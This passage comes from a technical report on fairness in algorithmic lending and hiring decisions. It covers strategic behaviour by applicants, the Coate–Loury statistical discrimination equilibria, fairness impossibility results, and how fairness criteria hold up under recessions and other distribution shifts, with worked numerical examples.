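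Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this into a definition. If Y is a person's label before anyone responds to the rule f, and Y_f is the label after they respond, the improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = E[Y_f] − E[Y]

A rule with a positive I(f) incentivises improvement, and any other rule incentivises gaming. This definition is coarse because I(f) is an average. A course that mostly teaches tricks counts as improvement if it also teaches a little algebra, and a rule can have a positive I(f) because members of A improve, even if members of B only game. A lender that cares about groups would have to calculate I(f) for each group.

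Predicting whether rewarding a behaviour will improve outcomes requires causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues describe a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Past data can show the same correlation in both cases, but rewarding contributions improves applicants' skills only in the first. Plausible guesses about causes can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

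A rule can induce improvement without using any feature that causes the label. Miller and colleagues give an example, which translates into lending as follows. Good financial habits make people more able to repay, and people who are able to repay build up savings. The lender looks only at savings, which are an effect of the label, ability to repay. Suppose that raising the balance by one unit takes 0.625 units of effort if habits stay the same, but only 0.5 if habits also improve by half a unit, because good habits make saving easier. Applicants then improve their habits, even though the lender never observes those habits.

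The main theorem shows that if an analyst knows which variables are directly linked, a procedure for designing such rules can be used to find which way the causation runs in every link. The procedure must always find a rule that induces improvement or correctly report that none exists. For each linked pair, the analyst treats one variable as the label and lets people change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the variable people can change causes the label; if it finds none, the label causes that variable. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

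Observational data generally cannot determine these directions, so designing good incentives requires something more, such as an experiment. The theorem does not rule out a solution, but it implies that any solution must address causal questions. It also affects the earlier result on social burden, which assumed that moving to features with a higher likelihood of repayment takes more effort. Miller and colleagues show that constructing a cost function with this property from data requires the same causal knowledge.

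### Which effort a rule can induce

Even a lender that knows what causes repayment may be unable to reward it, because it sees only applicants' features, not their effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied this problem for people who work to raise a score and whose costs are linear.

| One hour spent on | Savings balance | Payment record |
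|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | +2 | +2 |
| Borrowing from relatives to pad the account | +3 | 0 |
| Disputing late payments that really happened | 0 | +3 |

If the score weights the two features equally, an hour of budgeting adds 2 points and an hour of either trick adds 1.5, so applicants budget. If savings count for more than two thirds of the score, borrowing from relatives raises it more than budgeting does. The lender can therefore get applicants to budget by choosing the weights well. But if an hour of budgeting added only 1.4 to each feature, no weights would make it the best choice, because an applicant could split the hour between the two tricks and gain 1.5 on both. The lender would then need to observe something else, such as a year of account balances.

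*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to accept-or-reject decisions, where people invest enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing. It also covers people who misunderstand the rule or the causal links. In lending, for example, an applicant who doesn't know that budgeting helps both features may still choose a trick.

A lender that learns its rule from data has to account for both the features that people change in response to the rule and the labels that change as a result (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023, *Causal Strategic Classification*). One approach is to use only causal features. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) worked out when this succeeds. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment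 only because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the lender can't see.

Suppose an applicant repays if their income score plus family support reaches 60, and that support is worth either 0 or 10 points. Between 50 and 60, income alone doesn't determine whether someone will repay. If the lender requires an income score of 60 and everyone can raise their score by at least 10 points, everyone in this range reaches 60 and repays with or without family support. Those who can't reach 60 would have defaulted even with support. The rule therefore makes no errors, even if people become willing to work harder. Góis and colleagues prove this in general for cases where the ambiguous region is limited and people can make the effort to leave it. The second condition may hold for one group and not another. If members of group B can add only 5 points, the lender rejects those between 50 and 55 who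 would have repaid with their families' help.

When hidden factors matter at every income, the guarantee is weaker. A rule fitted only to causal features still has a bounded prediction loss after people respond. If the rule also uses education, its loss is unbounded, because applicants can change their education without changing their status. But the causal rule loses whatever education revealed about status. In simulations, Góis and colleagues found that the best rule put less weight on the non-causal feature as people became willing to spend more, and eventually ignored it. Their data were fully or partly synthetic, and real lenders seldom know which features are causal.

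The same work qualifies the earlier finding that guarding against gaming burdens applicants. It does burden them in the short term, because the lender accepts fewer people. But a borrower who gets a mortgage by gaming the criteria may default and lose the house. If that loss is large enough, applicants are better off on average with a lender that anticipates their behaviour. The loss must exceed the total extra effort and lost acceptances, divided by the share of applicants who avoid a bad loan by improving or by being turned down.

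### Two identical groups and two outcomes

So far, differences between groups have come from differences in costs. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that groups with identical abilities and costs can end up with different base rates. Their model concerns employers filling a demanding job:

1. Each worker decides whether to become qualified, at a cost that varies from person to person.
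2. An employer sees the worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker is qualified.
3. The employer combines the test result with a belief about what share of the group is qualified, and fills the job accordingly.
4. Workers anticipate this, and qualify if the gain in their chance of the job, multiplied by what it is worth, is at least their cost.

An equilibrium is a pair of beliefs, one for each group, that prove correct once everyone has responded to them.

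A version of their example has a test with three possible results: pass, fail and unclear. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. An employer gains 2 from a qualified hire and loses 3 from an unqualified one, so it hires only workers who are at least 60% likely to be qualified. By Bayes' rule, a worker with an unclear result is 60% likely to be qualified if exactly half the group is qualified. The cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers, and the job is worth 0.7 to everyone.

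| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers who get the job | 100% | 70% |
| Unqualified workers who get the job | 20% | 0% |
| Expected gain from qualifying | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Share of the group that qualifies | 56% | 49% |

If employers are lenient, 56% of workers qualify, compared with 49% if they are strict. Leniency is justified when more than half qualify and strictness when fewer do, so employers can be lenient towards group A and strict towards group B indefinitely, with correct beliefs about both. About 65% of A and 34% of B get the job, and the true positive rates are 100% for A and 70% for B.

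B would match A under the same treatment, so the gap does not reflect inherent ability, but a test on held-out data would show only that B is less qualified. No single employer could close the gap, because workers qualify before they know which employer they will meet. Employers and members of B would both do better in the lenient equilibrium than in the strict one.

### When a hiring quota works

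Coate and Loury study a quota that requires employers to give the job to the same share of each group. In the terms used for lending, this is demographic parity. They set aside the more obvious remedy, making employers treat equal test results equally, because a regulator usually can't see everything an employer sees.

Suppose B makes up 5% of workers. An employer could satisfy the quota by rejecting more of A or accepting more of B. Hiring a member of B who failed the test loses the employer 3. Rejecting a member of A with an unclear result loses about 0.28 on average, but there are 19 members of A for each member of B, so closing the gap by the same amount this way loses about 5.3. The employer therefore accepts all the unclear results from B and, at first, about 14% of the failures.

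This lowers the reward for qualifying, because unqualified members of B now have a better chance of getting the job. The share who qualify falls from 49% to 48%, so employers must accept more failures to meet the quota, and the reward falls again. The process settles with 44% of B qualified and employers accepting 21% of the failures. Both groups now get the job equally often, but a smaller share of B is qualified than before the quota. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the government lifts the quota, employers go back to rejecting unclear results from B.

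A small change in the numbers reverses the outcome. If the job is worth 0.6, and employers need only 43% of a group to qualify before they accept unclear results, the two self-confirming shares are 48% and 42%. The quota now raises the share of B that qualifies from 42% towards 48%. Once that share passes 43%, employers will accept unclear results without the quota, and the government can remove it.

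A higher standard excludes people but can also lead more of them to qualify, and whether a quota works depends on both effects. If exclusion always dominates, each hiring rate corresponds to only one standard. A quota that equalises hiring rates then also equalises standards, and the stereotype must disappear. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that this happens if the test reveals relatively little about who qualified, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average worker even under the strongest incentives. When neither condition holds, a quota may still work, but a patronising equilibrium becomes possible.

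They find that paying workers is generally more reliable than paying employers. In the first example, a bonus of 0.05 for each member of B who gets the job raises the share who qualify under strict employers to 52.5%. Because that is above half, strictness is no longer justified and employers become lenient. When the bonus ends, B settles at 56%, like A. A large subsidy to employers can backfire in the same way as a quota, by encouraging them to lower the standard. But if employers hire nobody from B, a bonus has no effect because no one expects to receive it, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

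Quotas have done better in laboratory experiments than the theory predicts. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears. Where the theory predicted a patronising equilibrium, participants invested more than expected. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, paid firms to hire workers from the group that faced discrimination, and subsidies of different sizes and durations practically eliminated the discrimination. Employers may start discriminating again once the subsidies end, however, and Coate and Loury set out to answer whether the improvement would be permanent.

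### Groups that look different to the rule

Later models changed where the intervention applies and what the institution sees. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen's 2018 labour-market model requires parity only for entry to a temporary job market, where workers build reputations. Employers in the permanent market then hire as they like. Good records improve the reputation of the whole group, so the requirement can eventually be lifted.

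*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu et al., 2020) also extends Coate and Loury's model. Workers still invest if they expect to benefit, but the model allows many features, and equally qualified people can have different features depending on their group. In an example about university admissions, qualified students score above 1200 on the SAT in one group and above 1500 in the other. The university starts with a single threshold of 1400. Students in the first group have less reason to invest, so fewer qualified students score between 1200 and 1500 the following year. The university then raises the threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

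The harm here comes from applying one standard to groups that differ, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it comes from applying different standards to identical groups. When no single rule is best for every group, there tend to be several stable outcomes, each favouring a different group. But using separate rules can also do harm if the features can't identify qualified people perfectly. A separate rule can then keep a group's qualification rate low where a joint rule would have raised it, as employers' strictness kept B's rate low.

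Liu and colleagues found that subsidising investment itself, for example tuition at a good school, raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate whether or not perfect prediction is possible. This is consistent with the earlier result that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off, because that subsidy paid for changes in appearance, such as test preparation that teaches nothing.

### Why the impossibility theorem binds

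Chouldechova's theorem, that an imperfect rule can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ, follows from counting accepted applicants. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the share of accepted applicants who repay. Accepted repayers make up p × TPR of the group, and accepted defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of the second to the first must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

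FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the report's first table, both groups had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, but the base rate was 80% in A and 50% in B. To match A's PPV of 94% at the same TPR, the lender would have to cut B's FPR to 5%, accepting 20 of B's would-be defaulters instead of 80. The groups would then have different FPRs. In the formula, if two groups have the same TPR and PPV, their FPRs can differ only if p/(1 − p) differs.

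The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect, as in the example at the start of this section, or if the base rates are equal. When people choose whether to become good risks, the base rate p depends partly on the rule, so an institution may be able to make it equal across groups. Analysts usually dismiss this possibility because they treat a lender's applicants as given, but in Coate and Loury's model, base rates of 56% and 49% arose because identical people faced different standards.

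### Steering the population

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) propose seeking a policy under which, after people have responded, the groups have equal base rates and the usual fairness criteria all hold. It must be the same policy throughout, because if an employer used one policy to equalise the groups and then switched to another to treat them equally, the second could make their base rates diverge again.

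Hiring by a single threshold cannot equalise both error rates and base rates if the interview is equally informative about both groups but training costs B more. Equal error rates then require the same threshold for both groups, which gives them the same reward for training, so B trains less and the base rates differ. In Coate and Loury's model, if B's costs are higher throughout and have no upper limit, the only policies that equalise both rates are those under which nobody in either group qualifies.

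A second model removes this obstacle by giving workers many skills, some trainable and some fixed. If training costs B twice as much as A, the employer can offset the difference by giving B's trainable skills more weight, so that their squared weights add up to twice A's. The employer then gives B's fixed skills correspondingly less weight, which keeps the error rates equal without affecting anyone's incentive to train. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such policies exist when there are enough skills of both kinds.

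The proof assumes normally distributed skills and quadratic costs. The experiments use a simulated labour market, where the criteria held almost exactly on training data and less closely on new workers. The employer must also know how people will respond in the long run, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They describe the policy as treating the groups equally in the sense that its rates are equal across groups, but two applicants with identical skills can have different chances because the weights depend on their group.

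### Changing what a decision is worth

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, don't expect differences in costs to fade. They first equalise the error rates by adding randomness to decisions, which is possible whenever the data are informative about both groups. They then adjust the stakes r, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than without one. A person with cost c becomes a good risk if

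c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

so the institution can raise a group's base rate by raising its stakes. Once the base rates match, predictive parity follows from the formula above.

Suppose the lender accepts 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones, and the cost of becoming a good risk is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in A and 1 in B. People with negative costs would repay without any reward. Becoming a good risk raises the chance of acceptance by 60 percentage points, so if acceptance is worth 1.67 to everyone, people with costs up to 1 become good risks. That is 84% of A and 50% of B, which gives a PPV of 95% in A and 80% in B. If the lender doubles the value of acceptance for B to 3.33, for instance with larger loans or lower interest, 84% of B become good risks and the two groups' results are identical.

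The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for people in different groups. Penn and Patty show that this difference is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. If the distributions cross, equal stakes can be enough, though the result is not always attractive.

| Costs in A | Costs in B | Stakes that equalise base rates | Base rate in both groups |
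|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, spread 1 | Centre 1, spread 1 | Higher for B | 84% |
| Centre 0, spread 2 | Centre 1, spread 1 | Equal, 3.33 | 84% |
| Centre 0, spread 2 | Centre −1, spread 1 | Equal, −3.33 | 16% |

In the last row, equal stakes satisfy every statistical criterion only if they are negative. The institution would have to make acceptance a punishment, so that most people in both groups avoided becoming good risks. Few would call that fair, so Penn and Patty also require that classification not discourage good behaviour, which rules this solution out.

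There is a reasonable case for unequal stakes. Governments already scale some fines to income and reserve some benefits for the poor, so people are used to the same decision having different consequences for different people. Stakes are also easier to adjust than the costs people face, which an institution may be unable to observe. Although equal stakes treat the groups alike, they guarantee a lower base rate in B when B's costs are higher throughout, and therefore either unequal errors or acceptances that mean different things in the two groups. Penn and Patty cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 decision in which the US Supreme Court required justification for formally neutral rules with a disparate impact, though they leave open whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy.

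The strongest objection to offering one group better terms is that it treats individuals with the same cost differently. In the example, a member of A with a cost of 1.5 gains too little from acceptance to make the effort worthwhile, while a member of B with the same cost gains enough. Group membership is a crude substitute for the burden a person faces. Income-scaled fines avoid this problem because they depend on each person's income. Offering better terms by race or sex would also face legal objections in many places, and someone has to pay for them. The method also works only for behaviour that people can still choose, which excludes a past conviction or a medical diagnosis.

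How long the unequal treatment must last also matters. Coate and Loury's bonus for members of B who get the job also makes the stakes unequal, but it can end once employers' beliefs have changed, because the groups in their model have the same costs. Penn and Patty's stakes must stay unequal for as long as the costs do. Lowering B's costs directly, as Liu and colleagues' tuition subsidy does, is therefore more attractive wherever an institution can do it.

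## Economic and population shifts

A lender's applicants also change for reasons unrelated to its rule. A recession leaves fewer people able to repay, a government lets borrowers pause their payments, migrants arrive without a local credit history, or the lender opens a branch in a region where it has no records. Unlike the shifts studied in performative prediction, these would happen under any rule, so the lender can study how they affect a fixed rule. The effect depends on which part of the population changes.

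### Three kinds of shift

With X for an applicant's features, Y for the label and G for the group, the standard kinds are:

- covariate shift: P(X | G) changes, but P(Y | X, G) stays the same
- label shift: P(Y | G) changes, but P(X | Y, G) stays the same
- concept shift: P(Y | X, G) changes

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate and label shift this way, separately for each group.

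As an example of covariate shift, suppose a lender accepts applicants with high scores, 90% of whom repay, and rejects those with low scores, 40% of whom would repay. Half the applicants in each group have high scores, so all four fairness criteria hold. The lender then expands into a region where only a quarter of group B's applicants have high scores, although people with each score repay as often as before. For group B, the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 25%, the true positive rate from 69% to 43% and the false positive rate from 14% to 5%. Predictive parity still holds, but only because every accepted applicant has the same 90% chance of repaying. If the lender accepted people at several levels of risk, a change in the proportion at each level could break that criterion too.

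Label shift occurs if a recession leaves fewer members of group B able to repay, but repayers and defaulters in the group each have the same distribution of features as before.

Migration can cause concept shift. A short credit file may once have belonged mostly to teenagers. After many people move to the country, it may belong to a 45-year-old who repaid loans elsewhere for two decades. The file looks the same, but the chance of repayment is higher.

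A fixed rule's acceptance rate in a group depends only on the distribution of features in that group, so demographic parity still holds after any change that does not alter this distribution. The rule's error rates depend on the feature distributions of repayers and defaulters separately, so equalized odds still holds if both distributions stay the same within each group. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) state both conditions in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*.

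| What changes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Label shift | Can fail | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Concept shift, same mix of features | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Only the relative sizes of A and B | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Label shift also changes P(Y | X, G), because when fewer people repay overall, those with a given score are less likely to repay. The concept shift in the table differs because the distribution of scores stays the same.

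### A recession that leaves the error rates alone

Suppose the lender's rule has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. A recession then causes label shift, which is larger in group B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
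| Acceptance rate | 56% | 50% | 44% | 32% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 86% | 80% | 73% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly throughout, but the gap in acceptance rates grows from 12 to 18 percentage points, and the gap in repayment rates among accepted applicants grows from 13 to 30 points. An auditor who checked only equalized odds would report no change, even though half of the loans to members of B now default.

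Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved the general rule. They let base rates change by different amounts in different groups, but assume that the features typical of each label within a group stay the same. Any fixed rule then keeps its true and false positive rates, so equal opportunity and equalized odds carry over. If π is a group's base rate, its acceptance rate is

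π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

In the example, the acceptance rate therefore moves by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points for each point the base rate moves. A rule that better separates repayers from defaulters has a larger gap between TPR and FPR, so its acceptance rates move more. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and how well fairness transfers.

Asiaee and Aryan also show when demographic parity can hold both before and after such a shift. Either the rule is no better than chance, or the changes in the base rates satisfy

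(TPR_A − FPR_A) × change in π_A = (TPR_B − FPR_B) × change in π_B

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the two base rates must change by the same number of points for the acceptance gap to stay constant. Had B's base rate fallen from 40% to 30%, the gap would have stayed at 12 points.

The recession preserves predictive parity only if it multiplies both groups' odds of repaying by the same factor, because the odds that an accepted applicant repays are the group's odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Here it multiplies the odds by 2/3 in A and 3/8 in B. Even if B's base rate had fallen only to 30%, the gap between the two groups' repayment rates among accepted applicants would have grown from 13 to 17 percentage points.

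The same factors apply to individual risk estimates. Before the recession, an applicant to whom the lender's model gave an 80% chance of repaying had odds of 4 to 1. Afterwards, the odds are 2.67 to 1 in A (a 73% chance) and 1.5 to 1 in B (a 60% chance). A lender that noticed this would probably raise its approval threshold. The recession itself left equalized odds intact, but the lender's response could break it, because error rates that match at one threshold need not match at a higher one.

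### When scores lag behind

Label shift is a convenient assumption, but it is doubtful in a real downturn. In the example, 20 of every 100 applicants in B turn from repayers into defaulters. The rule used to accept 16 of those 20. For the false positive rate to stay at 20%, it must now accept only four, so the scores of the other 12 must drop below the cutoff as soon as they lose the ability to repay. But a credit score mostly records past payments, so someone who lost a job last week has the same score as the week before.

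Suppose instead that no scores change and that the recession is equally likely to hit repayers the rule accepts and repayers it rejects. The base rates fall as before, to 50% and 20%.

| Gap between A and B, in percentage points | Before | After, scores follow ability to repay | After, scores unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 3 |
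| Accepted applicants who repay | 13 | 30 | 35 |

The false positive rate rises from 20% to 32% in A and 35% in B, and only 36% of the accepted members of B repay. Equal opportunity still holds because accepted and rejected repayers are assumed to default at the same rate in the recession. It would fail too if B's highest scorers worked in an industry that shut down. For example, if the rule had accepted 18 of the 20 new defaulters in B, B's true positive rate would fall to 70% while A's stayed at 80%.

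Most downturns probably fall between the two cases, with some people missing payments and losing points while others' scores lag behind their actual risk. A forbearance programme, which lets borrowers pause their payments, can increase this lag. If lenders report paused loans as up to date, scores stay high among people who couldn't pay without the programme. If one group uses the programme more than the other, the same score then corresponds to a different risk in each group.

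### Evidence from census data

Researchers long tested fair classifiers mainly on one dataset, UCI Adult, which comes from a 1994 US census survey. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues, introduced prediction tasks built from later census data, including data for all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. A model's fairness in one state did not reliably predict its fairness in another, but was relatively stable from year to year.

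Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million records from these surveys to compare shifts in the label, which was whether someone earned more than $50,000, with shifts in the features. Between states, by their measure, weekly working hours shifted about 280 times as much as the label, and race about 2,000 times as much. Within states between 2014 and 2018, the label shifted more than any feature, perhaps because rising wages took more people past $50,000.

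The difference helps to explain why fairness transferred less well across states than across years. Covariate shift can break all the criteria, while label shift preserves equalized odds but can break demographic parity. Chen and colleagues show that a model trained on 2014 data may violate demographic parity more by 2018. Stability between 2014 and 2018 is also weak evidence of stability in a recession, because the United States didn't have one in that period.

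### Evidence from medical models

Schrouff and colleagues studied how two medical models performed when moved from one setting to another. One identified skin conditions from photographs and patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American test cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

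To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph of the task, with age and sex affecting the medical condition and all three affecting the photographs. They then tested each variable for changes that its causes in the graph didn't explain, and found such changes in all of them. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and the images differed too. They call this a compound shift, and none of the assumptions under which fairness carries over held.

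The other model used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model performed poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and unusually well for that age group in the cardiac units. An audit that reported only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

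Correcting the model for fairness before the move made it less fair in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units, which cut the violation there almost to zero but raised it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups fell to 0.8 points in the general units but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. This result comes from one model in one hospital, but it shows that a fairness constraint can fit the old population so closely that it does harm in the new one.

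Later work had more success with medical images. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) reports that adding synthetic images to the training data improved performance and narrowed gaps between groups under distribution shift in three kinds of diagnostic task. The method can also learn from unlabelled data, which a hospital can collect at a new site before it has any diagnoses.

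### Telling a shift from noise

Fairness measurements also vary when the population hasn't changed. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, demonstrated this on eight datasets, including applications for home-equity credit. In one experiment, they trained one model per dataset and measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. In another, they also retrained the model on each sample. Measured fairness varied widely in both experiments, and the credit data were among the worst cases.

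In the recession example, suppose an auditor samples 500 applicants from each group before the recession and another 500 from each after it. The acceptance gap grows by six points, but the margin of error on that growth is about nine points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish it from chance. The gap in repayment among accepted applicants grows by 17 points, with a margin of about 12, so the auditor would probably detect that change if repayment records were already available.

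### Correcting for a change the lender can describe

If the lender knows how the mix of applicants will change, it can reweight its old records to match, without any records from the new population. Suppose the rule accepts 80% of repayers in A whatever their age. In B it accepts 70% of young repayers and 90% of older ones, and half of B's repayers are young, so B's overall rate is also 80% and equal opportunity holds. In a new region, 80% of B's repayers are young. The lender counts each young B repayer in its old records 1.6 times and each older one 0.4 times, and calculates that B's true positive rate will fall to 74%.

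The calculation assumes that, within each age group, applicants in the new region resemble those in the old one. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 400 repaying applicants carry about as much information as 294 unweighted ones.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, turned reweighting into a guarantee. Their method, Shifty, covers cases where the share of people with some attribute, such as age or sex, changes and everything else stays the same among people who share it. The user gives either the new shares or a range for each, and the method then works as follows:

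1. It splits the old data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a rule that is accurate and appears fair after reweighting.
3. It uses the other part to compute an upper confidence limit on the rule's unfairness, for the least favourable mix in the user's range.
4. It returns the rule if that limit is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on UCI Adult and on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Existing methods sometimes broke their fairness guarantees after the shift, whereas Shifty's rules kept theirs. Shifty rarely failed to find a solution, and with enough training data its rules were as accurate as those from methods without a guarantee. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling, so Shifty's assumption was true by design. The tests didn't measure how often real populations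 change in this way.

A lender facing a recession has a different problem, because it doesn't know the new base rates. Under label shift, it can work them out from its applicants before anyone defaults. The acceptance formula gives

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When B's acceptance rate falls from 44% to 32%, the lender can infer that B's base rate has fallen to (0.32 − 0.20)/0.60 = 20%. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses this idea to estimate the new base rates from unlabelled applicants. It then corrects each person's estimated chance of repaying and sets a threshold for each group to restore demographic parity.

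In one test on UCI Adult with simulated label shift, the method cut the gap in acceptance rates from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. But on synthetic data, resetting the thresholds without correcting the risk estimates did almost as well, leaving a gap of 2.3 points instead of 2.0. Restoring demographic parity on the synthetic data also raised the violation of equalized odds from about 3 points to 15. The method has to know each applicant's group and apply separate thresholds, which the law may forbid lenders to do.

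The formula is also badly wrong if scores lag behind the recession. If no scores change, B's acceptance rate stays at 44% and the formula still returns the pre-recession base rate of 40%, although only 20% of B's applicants would now repay.

### Guarding against changes nobody can describe

A lender that can't say what will change may still be willing to say how much. Chen and colleagues derive bounds on how unfair a fixed rule can become if the shift stays within a given limit. For demographic parity under label shift, with two groups,

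new gap ≤ old gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

where b_A and b_B are the largest changes in base rates that the lender considers possible. If these are 10 points in A and 20 in B, the bound in the recession example is 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 points. The actual gap after the recession is 18.

The bound is loose here because it allows A's acceptance rate to rise while B's falls. In a recession both usually fall, so the changes partly cancel out in the gap between them. If the lender assumes that A's base rate won't rise, the largest possible gap drops to 24 points, the difference between A's original 56% and B's new 32%.

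For covariate shift, the gap in acceptance rates can grow by at most the sum over the two groups of

√(β(1 − β) × Var(w))

where β is the group's old acceptance rate and w is how much more common an applicant's features have become. Suppose half of B's applicants used to be renters and half homeowners, and the split becomes 60 to 40, with no change among renters, among homeowners or in A. Then w is 1.2 for renters and 0.8 for homeowners, its variance is 0.04, and the bound on the growth of the gap is 9.9 points. The largest growth that could actually occur is 8.8 points, if the rule had accepted only homeowners. In this case the bound is close to the truth.

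Worst-case optimisation, also known as distributionally robust optimisation, trains or audits a rule against the least favourable population within some distance of the data. Ehyaei and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features must move to turn one population into another. In the simplest version, no applicant's features can move by more than a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is two points of score, 4% of A's repayers score up to two points below the bar, and 5% of B's repayers score up to two points above it. In the worst case, all of these A repayers gain loans and all of these B repayers lose them, so a rule that started with equal true positive rates ends with a gap of nine percentage points.

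Another version limits the average movement, so some people can move further if others move less. The algorithm reverses decisions one at a time, starting with those that widen the gap most per unit of movement, until the total movement reaches the limit. Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the worst-case gap computed from a sample is at least as large as the true gap with high probability. This was usually the case in 10,000 trials on the home-equity data.

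This certificate doesn't cover the recession, though, because it guarantees fairness only against changes in features. Ehyaei and colleagues treat group membership and labels as fixed, so every population they consider has the same base rates as the original data. A lender might reasonably use the certificate to allow for errors in recorded incomes, but would need another method to account for a wave of defaults.

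### Whether worst-case guarantees are too loose to use

A guarantee that permits a gap of 30 points is of little use to a lender aiming for five. On the census data, Chen and colleagues found that their bound for demographic parity overestimated the change between 2014 and 2018 but was of the same order of magnitude. When applied across states, the bound was useful only for some thresholds. It was therefore weaker for moves to a new region, where fairness is also harder to predict.

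The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, including the minorities that fairness criteria usually aim to protect. In a simplified limit given by Ehyaei and colleagues, the gap can grow by at most the share of all applicants who are close to the bar, divided by the share who belong to the smaller of the two sets of people being compared. If 2% of applicants are close to the bar and B's repayers make up 30% of applicants, with A's at least as numerous, the gap can grow by at most about 7 points. If B's repayers make up only 5%, the limit rises to 40 points.

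Narrowing the changes considered gives tighter guarantees. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) consider only changes in the relative sizes of the groups, and argue that this avoids the uselessly loose guarantees that worst-case optimisation can produce. They show that a rule satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. For example, if a rule accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate can range from 40% to 80% depending on the mix, and the width of that range is the demographic parity gap.

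The guarantee holds for every mix of groups, even if the lender doesn't know the new mix in advance. It keeps the lender's overall acceptance rate stable. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates would stay the same without the guarantee, because a change in group sizes alone can't alter it. The guarantee gives no protection if a recession changes who can repay within group B.

The objection is therefore strongest against guarantees that cover every population within some distance. It is weaker against those that cover a particular kind of change, which can be fairly tight and, in Shifty's case, don't reduce accuracy when data are plentiful. These tighter guarantees hold only if the lender is right about the kind of change. Compound shifts like those in the medical studies are especially difficult because, as Chen and colleagues note, their bounds for covariate and label shift can't simply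 be combined.

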